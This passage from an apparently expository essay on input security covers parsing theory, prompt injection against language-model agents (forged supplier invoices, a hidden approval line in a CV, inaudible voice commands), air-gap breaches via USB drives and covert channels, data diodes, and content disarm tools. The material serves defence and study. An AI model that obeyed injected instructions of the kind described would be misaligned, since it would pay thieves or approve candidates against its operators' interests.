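Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to use the simplest format that will do the job and to recognise the whole input before acting on any of it. They also argue that a system whose valid inputs cannot be simply parsed "cannot in practice be made secure". The undecidability results support this engineering claim but don't prove it. As with programs, a reader can refuse most of a complex format and accept a manageable part. Sassaman and colleagues recommend this for SQL, where each application can define the small subset of commands it needs and reject everything else. The office could likewise refuse PDFs and ask suppliers to fill in a fixed form.

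Such a form closes off many software flaws, but not all. Sassaman and colleagues say that a provably correct parser would greatly reduce what an attacker can reach, but would not make the rest of the system unexploitable. People need such a parser even for software they wrote themselves, since Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) warn in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”* that people cannot trust even their own code if it receives arbitrary inputs from the internet. But even a correct parser would accept a correctly formed record that contains a thief's account number.

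### Where natural language falls

This approach is difficult to apply to a language model because almost any text is valid input. A recogniser for valid input would accept almost everything, so it would be useless as a defence. A useful recogniser would have to accept only texts that won't make the model do something wrong. No grammar defines that set, which depends on the model, its instructions and the tools it can use.

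In *CBCL*, O'Connor (2026) puts the input to language-model agents in the most expressive class, alongside arbitrary programs, because an agent may run code in response to a message. O'Connor says that deciding whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm means solving undecidable problems. Amer and colleagues are more careful, proving undecidability only for messages to an idealised recipient that exactly executes any program a message describes, with unlimited time and memory. They write that an agent doesn't become such a recipient by reading documents, and that its susceptibility to prompt injection is a separate matter.

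The more careful position seems right for present agents. A deployed model reads and writes a limited amount of text, so in principle the office could test each invoice by running it through an isolated copy of the agent with the same settings and data. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts, so a much faster filter may not be able to replace this test. But even the full test would reveal only that the agent pays a certain account, and somebody would still have to know whether that account was the right one.

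O'Connor proposes that agents exchange messages in a restricted language, CBCL, instead of free text. It has eight basic message types, such as "tell" and "ask", and agents can define new ones within strict limits. O'Connor wrote 176 theorems about the language and its parser and had a computer check the proofs. They include proofs that the parser accepts exactly the valid messages and that adding new message types never makes the language harder to recognise.

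O'Connor notes that these restrictions prevent a CBCL message definition from adding up the line items in an invoice, so ordinary software outside the language would have to check the total. The guarantees also cover only syntax, not meaning. A CBCL message can contain a sentence in quotation marks, which the parser will correctly treat as text. If the receiving agent then gives that sentence to a language model, prompt injection becomes possible again.

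Recognition is more useful when applied to the model's output than to its input. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono concentrate on two kinds of output, structured data and calls to tools. Maitai, a company that hosts language models, told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured data and about 33% involved tool calls. Software can parse both strictly and enforce rules on them, for instance that a database tool never deletes anything. The office could therefore leave the invoice as free text but require the model to produce a payment record in a fixed format, which a simple program can recognise in full. An invoice could then influence the values in the record but could not add a new kind of command.

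### When a forged notice looks like a genuine one

A strict record still needs an account number, and the invoice may be the only source for it. Alongside their experiments on email agents, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a different kind of proof, which compares two possible states of the world. In *w*⁺, the supplier really has changed banks and paying the new account is right, while in *w*⁻, a thief wrote the notice of the change and paying is wrong. The thief has changed only inputs that an outsider can change, and nothing the agent has verified rules out the forgery.

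Let O(*w*) be everything the agent has in front of it when it decides, including its memory, earlier messages and the results of any checks. Let π(*o*, *a*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* after observing *o*. Theorem A.1 says that if O(*w*⁺) = O(*w*⁻), then

π(O(*w*⁻), *a*) + [1 − π(O(*w*⁺), *a*)] = 1

The first term is the probability of paying the thief, and the second is the probability of refusing the honest supplier. The agent observes the same thing in both states, so it pays with the same probability, *p*, in both. The two terms are therefore *p* and 1 − *p*, which sum to 1, so at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always reacts the same way to the same observation is certain to err in one of the two states.

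Nothing in the proof of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is specific to language models, so it applies equally to a clerk. The obstacle is missing information, so a reader with more intelligence or unlimited computing power would do no better with the same observation. Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle to checking programs, by contrast, as "computational, not informational", because that checker has the whole program.

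Suppose the office receives 1,000 invoices with new bank details, of which 990 are genuine and 10 are forged, and the agent can observe nothing that distinguishes the two groups. If it pays each invoice with probability *p*, it will on average pay 10*p* forged invoices and hold back 990(1 − *p*) genuine ones. If a clerk then phones the suppliers on numbers the office already had and confirms 900 of the genuine invoices, the agent can pay those 900 safely, but it still cannot tell the remaining 90 genuine invoices from the 10 forged ones.

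| Probability of paying an unconfirmed invoice | Forged invoices paid | Genuine invoices held, without call-backs | Genuine invoices held, after 900 confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 495 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 990 | 90 |

At a probability of 0.5, the agent pays half of the forged invoices and holds half of the genuine ones, so the two error rates sum to 1, as the theorem requires. They also sum to 1 in the other rows and for the 100 unconfirmed invoices after the call-backs. The number of mistakes and their cost can still vary a great deal.

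Before the call-backs, there are 99 genuine invoices for each forged one, so holding everything is cheaper than paying everything only if paying a forged invoice costs more than 99 times as much as holding a genuine one. Among the invoices still unconfirmed after the call-backs, the ratio is 9 to 1, and the threshold falls to 9 times. Paying at random is never cheaper on average than the better of paying all or holding all, because the expected cost is linear in *p*. The call-backs didn't improve the agent's judgement of the doubtful invoices, but they greatly reduced the number of honest suppliers who had to wait.

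The calculation assumes that the clerk never confirms a forged invoice. If the clerk could confirm all 990 genuine ones, the office could pay them and hold the other 10 without any errors.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not show that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which standard decides whether an action is appropriate. The theorem takes that standard as given. Extra verification can remove a pair. For example, the agent could check cryptographic proof of who sent a message, ask the user or consult outside records. A corollary extends the trade-off to every verification method available to an agent, but it assumes that each method leaves at least one such pair.

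*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* predicts that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because each verification method covers only some claims while an attacker can keep inventing new situations. For example, an email might urge an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday, and the agent may have no record of the client to check. The argument is plausible but informal, and the "always" in the title depends on it. An office that makes one kind of payment to known suppliers can check most of the claims that matter, but a general assistant that deals with strangers on many subjects has a much harder task.

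### How the proofs apply to the three routes

The results on undecidability and input formats apply most directly to flaws in the software that opens an invoice, and to programs hidden inside the invoice. The office has a good remedy for both, which is to accept only a simple format. The undecidability results also apply to AI boxing, where the suspect program is the AI itself, but people may be less willing to accept a restricted format or program there.

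The indistinguishability theorem applies to false information that the reader believes, and to injected instructions that rest on a false claim the agent cannot check, such as a forged approval from a department head. It has little bearing on software flaws, because a file that exploits one usually differs from a harmless file in ways that a strict parser can detect.

None of these proofs settles the case of the line hidden in a job applicant's CV. A strict output format would limit the recruiter's model to a verdict, but the line could still lead it to return "approve", which is a permitted verdict. The indistinguishability theorem doesn't apply, because the hidden line makes the CV different from an honest one. A careful reader could notice the line and ignore it, but experiments are needed to measure how often current models do this.

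## Breaches of air-gapped networks: laboratory demonstrations and real cases

An attacker has to get data into the accounts office's computer to misuse it, and also has to get data out to steal its secrets. Laboratory researchers have concentrated on getting data out, and have shown that an isolated computer already running the attacker's malware (hostile software) can leak data through light, sound, heat or radio waves. Investigators have mostly traced real breaches to ordinary USB drives, which staff plugged in to move data they needed across the gap.

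### Data that leaves by light, sound, heat or radio

Many of the laboratory demonstrations come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. *Mind The Gap*, a survey by Guri (2024), lists leaks through cooling-fan noise, keyboard lights, radio emissions from cables, magnetic fields and table vibrations. These are covert channels in Lampson's sense because none of them was intended to carry information.

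The fastest channels are millions of times faster than the slowest. The table below combines figures from *LED-it-GO* (2017), a paper on leaking data through a hard drive's activity light, and Park, Yoo and colleagues' *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (2023). The last column shows how long each medium would take to send a 512-bit encryption key, Millen's example of a small but valuable secret.

| Medium | Reported rate | Reported distance | Time to send a 512-bit key |
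|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 64 hours to 3 weeks |
| Vibration | about 0.5 bits a second | a nearby device | 17 minutes |
| Sound | 0.25 to 100 bits a second | up to about 15 m | 5 seconds to 34 minutes |
| Power lines | 10 bits a second | the length of the line | 51 seconds |
| Radio emissions | 1 to 4,800 bits a second | about 5 to 10 m | 0.1 seconds to 9 minutes |
| Light | 15 to 4,000 bits a second | line of sight | 0.1 to 34 seconds |

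A slow channel may be enough for a key but not for documents. A one-megabyte file would take 33 minutes over the fastest light channel in the table and more than a century by heat. Park and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, data often moves much more slowly than the published rates suggest, because an attacker has to avoid being noticed, keep the receiver close enough and cope with noise or obstacles. They estimate that a transmission could take from a few minutes to several days.

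The attacker must also have infected the computer already. Park and colleagues assume that malware has entered the closed network, through a supplier or someone who was deceived, and has infected a computer there. They also assume that nothing interferes with the signal. In Guri's survey, too, attackers get in and collect data before sending it out. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) tested whether a smartwatch could pick up sound too high for people to hear. To use this channel, an attacker would have to infect both the isolated computer and a watch worn by an employee or visitor.

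Some channels can also carry data inward. Two neighbouring computers can signal to each other by heat, and Park and colleagues note that an attacker could use this to send a short command to malware on the isolated machine. But the malware must already be installed, because an ordinary computer doesn't treat changes in its temperature as instructions.

A voice assistant, by contrast, is built to act on sound. Guri's smartwatch paper mentions DolphinAttack, in which researchers gave assistants such as Siri and Alexa commands at frequencies that people cannot hear. The attack needed no malware in place beforehand, because the commands arrived through the microphone, which the assistant has to listen to in order to work.

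When defenders block one medium, researchers often find another. Some secure sites ban loudspeakers, but researchers have sent data using the noise of fans, disks and power supplies. Metal enclosures block radio waves but let low-frequency magnetic fields through. *SPECTER* (October 2026) added a channel that uses a computer's control over the power to its USB devices, although users might notice notifications or a device cutting out. Researchers keep finding new channels, which supports Lampson's doubt that anyone could identify them all.

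### What 17 attack toolsets had in common

The security software company ESET (2021) compared all 17 toolsets for attacking air-gapped networks that were publicly known at the time. All of them targeted Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no actual or suspected case of attackers using the kind of covert physical transmission that researchers demonstrate in laboratories.

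More than 75% of the toolsets used malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drive, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from there. A shortcut points to another file, and an autorun file specifies what Windows launches when someone connects a drive. In the ten years before the study, Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts. But an isolated computer cannot download a patch, so somebody has to bring it in. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned in the company's press release on the study that an air gap does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits" (ESET, 2021).

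ESET divided the toolsets into connected and offline ones. With a connected toolset, the attacker first infects one of the organisation's internet-connected computers, often through a malicious email. Malware on that computer adds hostile files to any USB drive plugged into it. An employee then carries a drive to the isolated network. With the most capable connected toolsets, the drive brings commands in and takes stolen data out on each trip, so the attacker can control the isolated computer from another country.

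Offline toolsets, which are rarer, involve no internet-connected computer. Someone on site appears to prepare the drive, run the malware and collect the results. About half of the 17 toolsets could only send information out. Their operators could not send the malware new orders, so they had to decide in advance what it would do.

ESET also sorted the attacks by how the attackers got their code running on the first isolated machine. Some exploited a software flaw, so the code ran without any action by the user. Others relied on an employee opening a disguised document or installing a doctored program they believed was genuine. These are also two of the ways an invoice can do harm, by exploiting a software flaw or by creating a false belief. In a third group, an accomplice with access to the machine started the code deliberately, and checking incoming data does not make that person more trustworthy.

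### Pilots, plant engineers and embassy staff

In 2008, malware called Agent.btz infected a classified US military network. Guri describes it as spreading through USB drives and other removable storage. A post by LampLighter (2026), *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, quotes an article in The Register about Air Force pilots who planned missions over Afghanistan with infected drives. The pilots used discs and USB drives to move mission data onto classified computers. According to Guri, the Department of Defense responded by banning removable flash drives from all government computers. The ban removed one means of transfer, but pilots still needed mission data on classified computers. Some experts attribute Agent.btz to Turla, a group that SecurityWeek links to Russia, while ESET notes that others are unconvinced.

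Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, sabotaged equipment at a nuclear facility in Iran. How it first got in is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Guri cites media reports that it came in on a USB drive, while *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* lists an infected drive as one suspected route. A drive is plausible because engineers at such plants have to load new programs and settings onto the computers that control the machinery, and without a network connection they must bring the files in by hand. ESET describes the Windows shortcut flaw associated with Stuxnet as the most famous example of how malware can start without the user's help.

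*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* notes that an attacker who gets malware across an air gap in this way receives no immediate feedback and can carry out only attacks prepared in advance. This would seriously hamper a spy, who gains nothing until the data comes back. A saboteur who has prepared well enough can manage without feedback, because the damage happens inside the plant.

The group researchers call GoldenJackal spies on governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes the group's attack on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected its tools in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country with a second, more flexible toolset.

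The embassy attack depended on a USB drive crossing the air gap several times. Someone plugged an infected drive into an isolated computer and opened what looked like a folder. This installed malware, which collected information about the computer and saved it on the drive. When the drive went back into an internet-connected computer, malware there sent the information to the attackers and received more programs from them. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, the installed malware ran those programs automatically.

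Embassy staff unknowingly carried data for the attackers in both directions. An office that keeps sensitive files on one computer and uses another for the internet has to move documents between them somehow. One transfer would have been enough to infect the embassy's isolated computer, but the drive had to keep going back and forth before the attackers could choose what to run there.

### Breaches disclosed in 2026

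USB drives are still the usual way into air-gapped networks. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign that it calls Ruby Jumper and attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes one tool that spreads to isolated computers on removable drives and another that uses the drives to relay commands and stolen data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, the campaign used six tools, five of them previously undocumented. Zscaler shows what the tools can do but does not identify an air-gapped network that they reached.

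A case from Japan has a known victim, the country's army. BenLurkin's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026), a repost of a Newsweek article, attributes the details to the newspaper Nikkei, which cited internal army documents. The army received eight USB drives in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake. Six carried malware that infects a computer as soon as someone plugs the drive in. Japan's military keeps classified information on a closed network and uses portable storage to bring in outside data when necessary, which is how the malware spread inside.

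Army rules required staff to scan external drives on receipt and during use, but nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier near Osaka reported a slow computer. Investigators found that staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements. Antipov (2026), in *Вирус из Китая проник в закрытую систему японской армии через обычный USB-накопитель*, says that the military broke its own security rules. If so, the case is weak evidence against scanning itself, but it shows that staff may not follow a written rule in an emergency.

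In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described an operation by a Chinese group, Velvet Ant. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети* that the group spied undetected inside an isolated network for ten years. Removable drives are only one possible explanation, so it would be wrong to count this breach as a removable-drive case without evidence of how the attackers got in.

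GoldenJackal's two toolsets and Ruby Jumper raise ESET's count from 17 to at least 20. A looser count would reach 21 by including WispRider, which Guri also mentions. Check Point reported WispRider in 2023, and it spreads by USB to systems that may be isolated. These totals are approximate, since ESET's own researchers debated what should count as air-gap malware. The reports on the additional toolsets describe no transmission by light, sound or heat.

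### How much the case record can prove

ESET's study counted a toolset only if it had a hidden offline way to communicate between the isolated computer and the attacker, at least for sending data out. This excludes malware that gets in, does damage and sends nothing back. It might also exclude the infected drives in Japan, unless someone shows that the malware could return data. The study is therefore better evidence about how spies operate than about breaches in general. In a 2024 release, ESET said the purpose of such attacks is always espionage, although its 2021 study had noted sabotage in at least one toolset.

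The total number of attacks on air-gapped networks is unknown because some may not have been discovered. ESET learns of new malware partly from reports that its products send back automatically, but a computer on an air-gapped network sends none. The company acknowledges this as a significant blind spot. Several of the 17 toolsets had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the share of all toolsets, discovered or not, that use an exotic channel such as light or sound. If the 17 known toolsets were a random sample, the chance that none of them would use such a channel is

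(1 − *p*)¹⁷

Suppose investigators are equally likely to discover every toolset. The chance of finding no exotic channels in 17 cases then drops below 5% once more than about 16% of toolsets use them, so they would probably be uncommon. But if investigators are only one-tenth as likely to discover a toolset that uses an exotic channel, the same 17 cases would be compatible with a share of up to about 66%. Nobody knows the true difference in detection rates, so the absence of exotic channels from the record is weaker evidence that they are rare than the count alone suggests.

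Leaked documents provide a little evidence that doesn't depend on anyone detecting the malware. Three of the 17 toolsets are known only from the Vault 7 leaks of documents about CIA hacking tools, and those three used USB drives like the rest. But an earlier leak, of a US National Security Agency catalogue, described USB equipment with a hidden radio transmitter for communicating with software on air-gapped computers. At least one intelligence agency therefore had a radio channel available, though in purpose-built hardware rather than in malware on an unmodified computer. Some people have also alleged that real attacks used exotic channels. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported malware that communicated by ultrasound, but in 2021 ESET wrote that no peer-reviewed case of an attack using such channels had been publicly analysed and disclosed.

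The evidence about how data left is also less complete than the evidence about how malware got in. Ramsay, one of the toolsets on ESET's list, hid documents on infected computers for later collection. A report quoted on the blog Schneier on Security in 2020 said that ESET could not identify the part of Ramsay that sent the documents out or determine how its operators retrieved them. The 2021 study still listed USB drives as the medium for all 17 toolsets. Ramsay's operators may well have used USB drives, but this looks more like an inference than an observation.

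ESET also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells software that scans computers and drives. It advises organisations to deal first with techniques that attackers have used, and then with theoretical ones. Guri's group looks for new channels, so it has a professional interest in people taking those channels seriously. ESET drew on published work from more than ten organisations, so its finding on USB drives doesn't rest on its own data alone. But security companies in general are better placed to find malicious files on a drive than to notice a flickering light.

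Counts of malware also leave out people who carry secrets out themselves. Guri's survey includes Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor who reportedly copied classified documents onto portable storage in 2013. He had authorised access, so he didn't need to break in or use an exotic channel to get data out. The Hindustan Times article *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) covers a warning from the head of the Indian Air Force and describes the risk that insiders pose to India's air-gapped defence networks.

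### Getting in without having to get out

The laboratory results and the real cases are consistent because they mostly concern different stages of a breach. The laboratory work shows that an infected computer can send data out without a network or a drive. The cases show how computers became infected, and where investigators know the route, it was usually a transfer that the organisation allowed. The other ways in that Guri lists include compromised suppliers, configuration mistakes and employees tricked into giving up their credentials. An attack through a supplier also relies on a permitted transfer, because the organisation installs the supplier's product itself, whereas an attack through a badly configured connection relies on incomplete isolation.

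Air gaps are still useful. ESET observes that breaching one takes far more resources than breaching a connected system, and that only well-organised groups, usually linked to states, are known to have built tools for it. South Korean government bodies began separating their internal networks from the internet in 2008, and Park and colleagues cite official reports that security incidents fell significantly once the separation rules were in force. Those reports come from the authorities responsible for the policy, but the effect is plausible because isolation prevents every attack that needs a live connection.

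Attackers have also had little reason to develop unusual ways of getting data out, such as light or sound, because a drive that brings malware in can usually carry data out. These methods would be more useful at a site that accepts drives but never lets them leave. A spy there would need to get data out, but a saboteur would not, nor would a thief who only wants the accounts office to pay a false invoice.

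## Import checks, one-way links and software updates

A USB drive that brings files to an isolated computer can also carry files away, as the attack on the embassy in Belarus showed. Organisations that regularly move data across an air gap can replace the drive with fixed equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists the common parts of such a system, including data diodes, which control which way data travels, and content filters, which check what passes through. One use it lists is moving business files into an isolated system, as the accounts office needs to do with its invoices.

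### Links that carry data one way

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. In a common design, an optical fibre joins a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so no software there can send a signal back along the fibre. A firewall can also block return traffic, but someone may reconfigure it by mistake. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for computers that control machinery, points out that a diode rules out this kind of mistake. The drawback is that the sender gets no acknowledgement and cannot tell whether a file arrived intact.

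A diode's protection depends on which way it points. A power station can use one to send readings to its head office, and then nothing at the head office can reach the machinery through that link. The NCSC recommends outbound-only connections where possible. The accounts office can't receive invoices over an outbound-only link. If it points the diode inwards, the bank details can't leak out through the link, but every invoice still gets in, including forged ones and ones carrying malware.

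An inward diode would have made the embassy attack much less useful to GoldenJackal, which relied on the drive's return trips, but the first infection could still have succeeded. The NCSC says a diode "solely ensures data directionality" and distinguishes it from a full cross-domain system, which also checks the data that crosses between areas of different trust.

The office also has to send payment orders to the bank, so it might add a second diode pointing outwards. The NCSC calls this arrangement an "anti-pattern", a design to avoid, if software on the trusted side both processes untrusted content and manages the traffic in both directions. An attacker who took over that software could send data in and out, much as over an ordinary connection. The NCSC does see a use for inward diodes with data that is hard to inspect, such as network logs going to an isolated monitoring system.

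### Rebuilding a file before it crosses

According to Glasswall, a company that sells file-cleaning software, the NCSC's pattern for safely importing data recommends converting complex file formats into simple ones that are easy to verify, and preventing active code from running on the destination system. The office might convert each PDF invoice to plain text or to a record with a few fixed fields. This gives the office the advantages of a recognisable input language even when suppliers keep sending PDFs.

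The converter has to read the original file, so a hostile invoice may exploit a flaw in the converter. *ImSan*, an image-rebuilding tool in *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024), for example, relies on an image library in which researchers reported two vulnerabilities in 2022, and the paper advises running the tool in an isolated environment. A safer design puts the converter on the less trusted side and a much simpler checker after it. If an invoice takes over the converter, the checker still rejects anything that is not a valid record. The NCSC expects hardware to verify at least the structure of untrusted content, because software parsers have flaws too, so it does not accept a diode followed by ordinary parsing software on the trusted side as a cross-domain system. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus recommends generating the code that validates incoming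 data from a machine-readable description of the format, which leaves less room for errors in handwritten code.

The NCSC has since revised its general approach. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate risk between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between trust zones, and that the agency will gradually replace the older import pattern with new ones.

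Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) tools extract the content people want from a file, such as the text or the pixels, and write only that into a new file. Unlike a malware scanner, a CDR tool doesn't have to recognise that a file is malicious. *AI ATAC 1* (2023) evaluated eight malware detectors and found that they caught roughly half of the malicious files on average. Of 4,575 malicious HTML files, the best detector caught 73%, and four caught none. Detectors have scored much better in other tests, partly because results depend on the sample.

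In *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction*, Belkind, Dubin and Dvir (2023) tested the method on 1,805 malicious JPEG images. Their system copied the pixels into a new file, converted it to another format and back, and slightly resized and filtered the picture to destroy any messages hidden in the pixels. It rebuilt 1,592 of the images and rejected the other 213 as unreadable or too large. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, found no malware in the rebuilt images.

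Belkind and colleagues also tested each step separately. Resizing and filtering the pictures cleaned none of the malicious files, while converting the format cleaned all of those it could process. The malware was in parts of the file outside the pixels, which the conversion left out of the new file. This explanation is stronger evidence that conversion works than the test result, because the scanners that checked the output can miss malware too.

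Commercial tests have also produced perfect scores. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* (2024) gives one product, OPSWAT's Deep CDR, 100% against every type of attack tested, but doesn't give the number of files in the test. OPSWAT (2026) announced another perfect result, from the laboratory AV-Comparatives, on more than 300 cases in about 50 file formats. If 300 cases were a random sample of real attacks, a tool that missed 1% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of passing them all, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Real attackers can also choose files that the tool handles badly. Both tests concentrated on exploits, macros (small programs inside documents) and other hidden code, and neither lists documents that are harmful only because they contain false information.

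Belkind and colleagues acknowledge that CDR may miss attacks its designers didn't know about and can remove functions people need. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) adds that some flaws lie in the program that opens the file, so the tool needs specific rules to recognise files that exploit them. A digital signature covers the exact contents of the original file and no longer matches the rebuilt version, so an office that relies on suppliers' signatures has to verify them before conversion. When a signature covers the whole file as a string of bytes, software can verify it without interpreting the file's contents. MITRE recommends verifying signatures first for data that programs unpack into internal objects, because unpacking can itself run vulnerable code.

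### Words that survive the conversion

Rebuilding a file is less effective against text that an AI model obeys, because rebuilding is supposed to preserve the text. It can still remove text that only the model would see. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a system that converts journal manuscripts to plain text for three language models. The system deletes white text on a white background, text of size zero and invisible characters. If a file's text layer differs from what appears on the page, the system sends the file to a person for inspection.

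This would catch a hidden line in a job applicant's CV, and it also lets human checkers see the words that the model receives. But an instruction in ordinary visible type passes through unchanged. No simpler format would remove it and keep the applicant's own sentences, since both are already plain text. The office can do better with suppliers by requiring a fixed record of numbers, as long as it doesn't need written explanations.

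The NCSC also advises checking data against a schema, a description of the structures and values that the system expects. This can reject an account number with the wrong number of digits or an amount outside the agreed range, but it accepts a thief's real account number. Accurate conversion helps the thief. Belkind and colleagues' rebuilt images scored 0.96 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match, so a forged invoice would probably remain readable.

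### Clark–Wilson and the missing filters

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model based on commercial practice. It separates trusted data, such as the office's ledger, from unconstrained data, such as an invoice. Only a small number of certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change the trusted data. A transformation procedure may read an invoice, but it must either reject the data or, in effect, endorse it by turning it into something that meets the rules for trusted data.

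Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, express the rule as

flow(*u*, *s*, *I*) ⇒ filter(*s*, *I*)

If information can flow from a program *u* to a trusted program *s* through an input *I*, then *s* has to filter that input. The original model also requires a proof that the trusted program behaves correctly, and Shankar and colleagues observe that hardly any widely used system has such a proof. They propose a weaker version, CW-Lite:

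flow(*u*, *s*, *I*) and not filter(*s*, *I*) ⇒ integrity(*u*) ≥ integrity(*s*)

A program may therefore read unfiltered input only from a source at least as trustworthy as itself. The payments program could read its approval rules without a filter, as long as no untrusted program can write to them, but it would need a filter for the invoices.

Shankar and colleagues tested this on OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, and vsftpd, which transfers files. Both ran on a version of Linux from the mid-2000s with SELinux, a system that restricts what each program may access. The basic SELinux policy had more than 5,000 rules granting permissions, too many for anyone to trace by hand, so they used a tool called Gokyo to search it for every path by which an untrusted program could influence a trusted one.

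The default policies for both programs allowed such paths. In one case, 200 kinds of untrusted program could write to a terminal that OpenSSH's privileged parts were allowed to read but never needed to. Shankar and colleagues set aside the conflicts they could resolve from general knowledge of the system, which left 15 read permissions to examine for OpenSSH. The program needed only three of them, which let it accept new connections, communicate with the user's terminal, and receive commands from its own unprivileged part. The policy's writers had often used shortcuts that granted permissions in large blocks.

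These were configuration errors, and Shankar and colleagues note that not every such path leads to a working attack. The study also didn't test the filters. If a programmer marks an input as filtered, the analysis assumes that the filter works. For OpenSSH and vsftpd, the method left few enough inputs to examine closely. It would do the same for a payments program that reads invoices with a language model, but somebody would still have to find a filter that works for natural language.

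### Phones that open messages by themselves

Messaging apps may process an attachment before the phone's owner sees it, in order to show previews and notifications. Choosing not to open a suspicious attachment therefore may not protect the owner. Spyware companies have exploited flaws in the software that interprets these messages, in what researchers call zero-click attacks because the owner doesn't have to do anything. The attacker needs only a way to send the phone a message, such as its number.

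Nexor's *Zero Trust and Interoperability* quotes an NCSC design principle for handling outside input: "Transform, validate, or render it safely." Apple's BlastDoor, introduced with iOS 14 in 2020, unpacks incoming iMessages in a separate process with very limited access to the rest of the phone. Apple wrote much of it in Swift, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. If a message takes over this process, the attacker usually needs another flaw to reach the owner's data.

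In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group had still infected iPhones through iMessage. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies software flaws, traced the attack to image-handling code that ran outside BlastDoor. Apple later moved the processing of those images into BlastDoor. Citizen Lab reported another zero-click attack through iMessage in 2023. In June 2025 it reported forensic evidence that spyware from another company, Paragon, had targeted two journalists' iPhones the same way. Apple fixed the flaws each time.

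These cases show that isolating a parser doesn't make a phone safe from hostile messages. They don't establish how often BlastDoor fails, because investigators mostly examine phones that an attack has already reached, and an attack that BlastDoor stops may leave little trace. In the 2021 attack, some of the message went to code outside the protected process, so the attack exposed a gap in BlastDoor's coverage rather than a weakness in its isolation.

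Since 2022 Apple has also offered Lockdown Mode for people who expect to be targeted. It blocks most types of message attachment, which reduces what the phone has to read but removes features that most owners want.

### Updates as input that a computer has to trust

Software updates are also data a system must read, because a computer that doesn't get them keeps every flaw in its current software. ESET found such flaws in isolated networks where nobody had brought in the patches. The NCSC warns that an organisation can make a product obsolete by choosing not to update it. It also says that up-to-date software counts as obsolete if it depends on an obsolete operating system, and that obsolete products should not provide security controls. Where machinery is difficult to update, the NCSC recommends investing in boundary equipment that engineers can update and replace without stopping the machinery.

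The controls that work on invoices don't work well on updates, because an update usually contains a program. Belkind and colleagues note that CDR is unsuitable for executable files, since removing the active parts would break the software. New Zealand's GCSB (2025), a government security agency, tells other agencies to block all executables and active content from entering systems classified Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Taken literally, that would also block security updates, so they need a separate and more trusted route. Most computers rely on a digital signature, which shows that the update came from the supplier and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the supplier's own copy was safe.

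In 2020 attackers took advantage of this at SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. They inserted malicious code into updates while the company was building them. SolarWinds then signed the updates and distributed them between March and June, so customers who followed the usual advice to install updates promptly and check their signatures still received the malicious code. The company told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the affected versions. In February 2021 the White House said that the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, under 1% of that total. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

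The malicious code needed to contact the attackers for instructions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised it. An inward diode would have had the same effect, because it would have let the update in but stopped the code from sending anything back over the link.

A one-way link would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because a faulty update can do damage without sending anything back. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives new rules for detecting attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company distributed a faulty rules file. The new rules referred to a 21st input value, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted area and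 Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the file before release, but the checking program was written as if the software would supply 21 values, so it missed the fault. The invoices that two programs read differently got past their check for the same reason.

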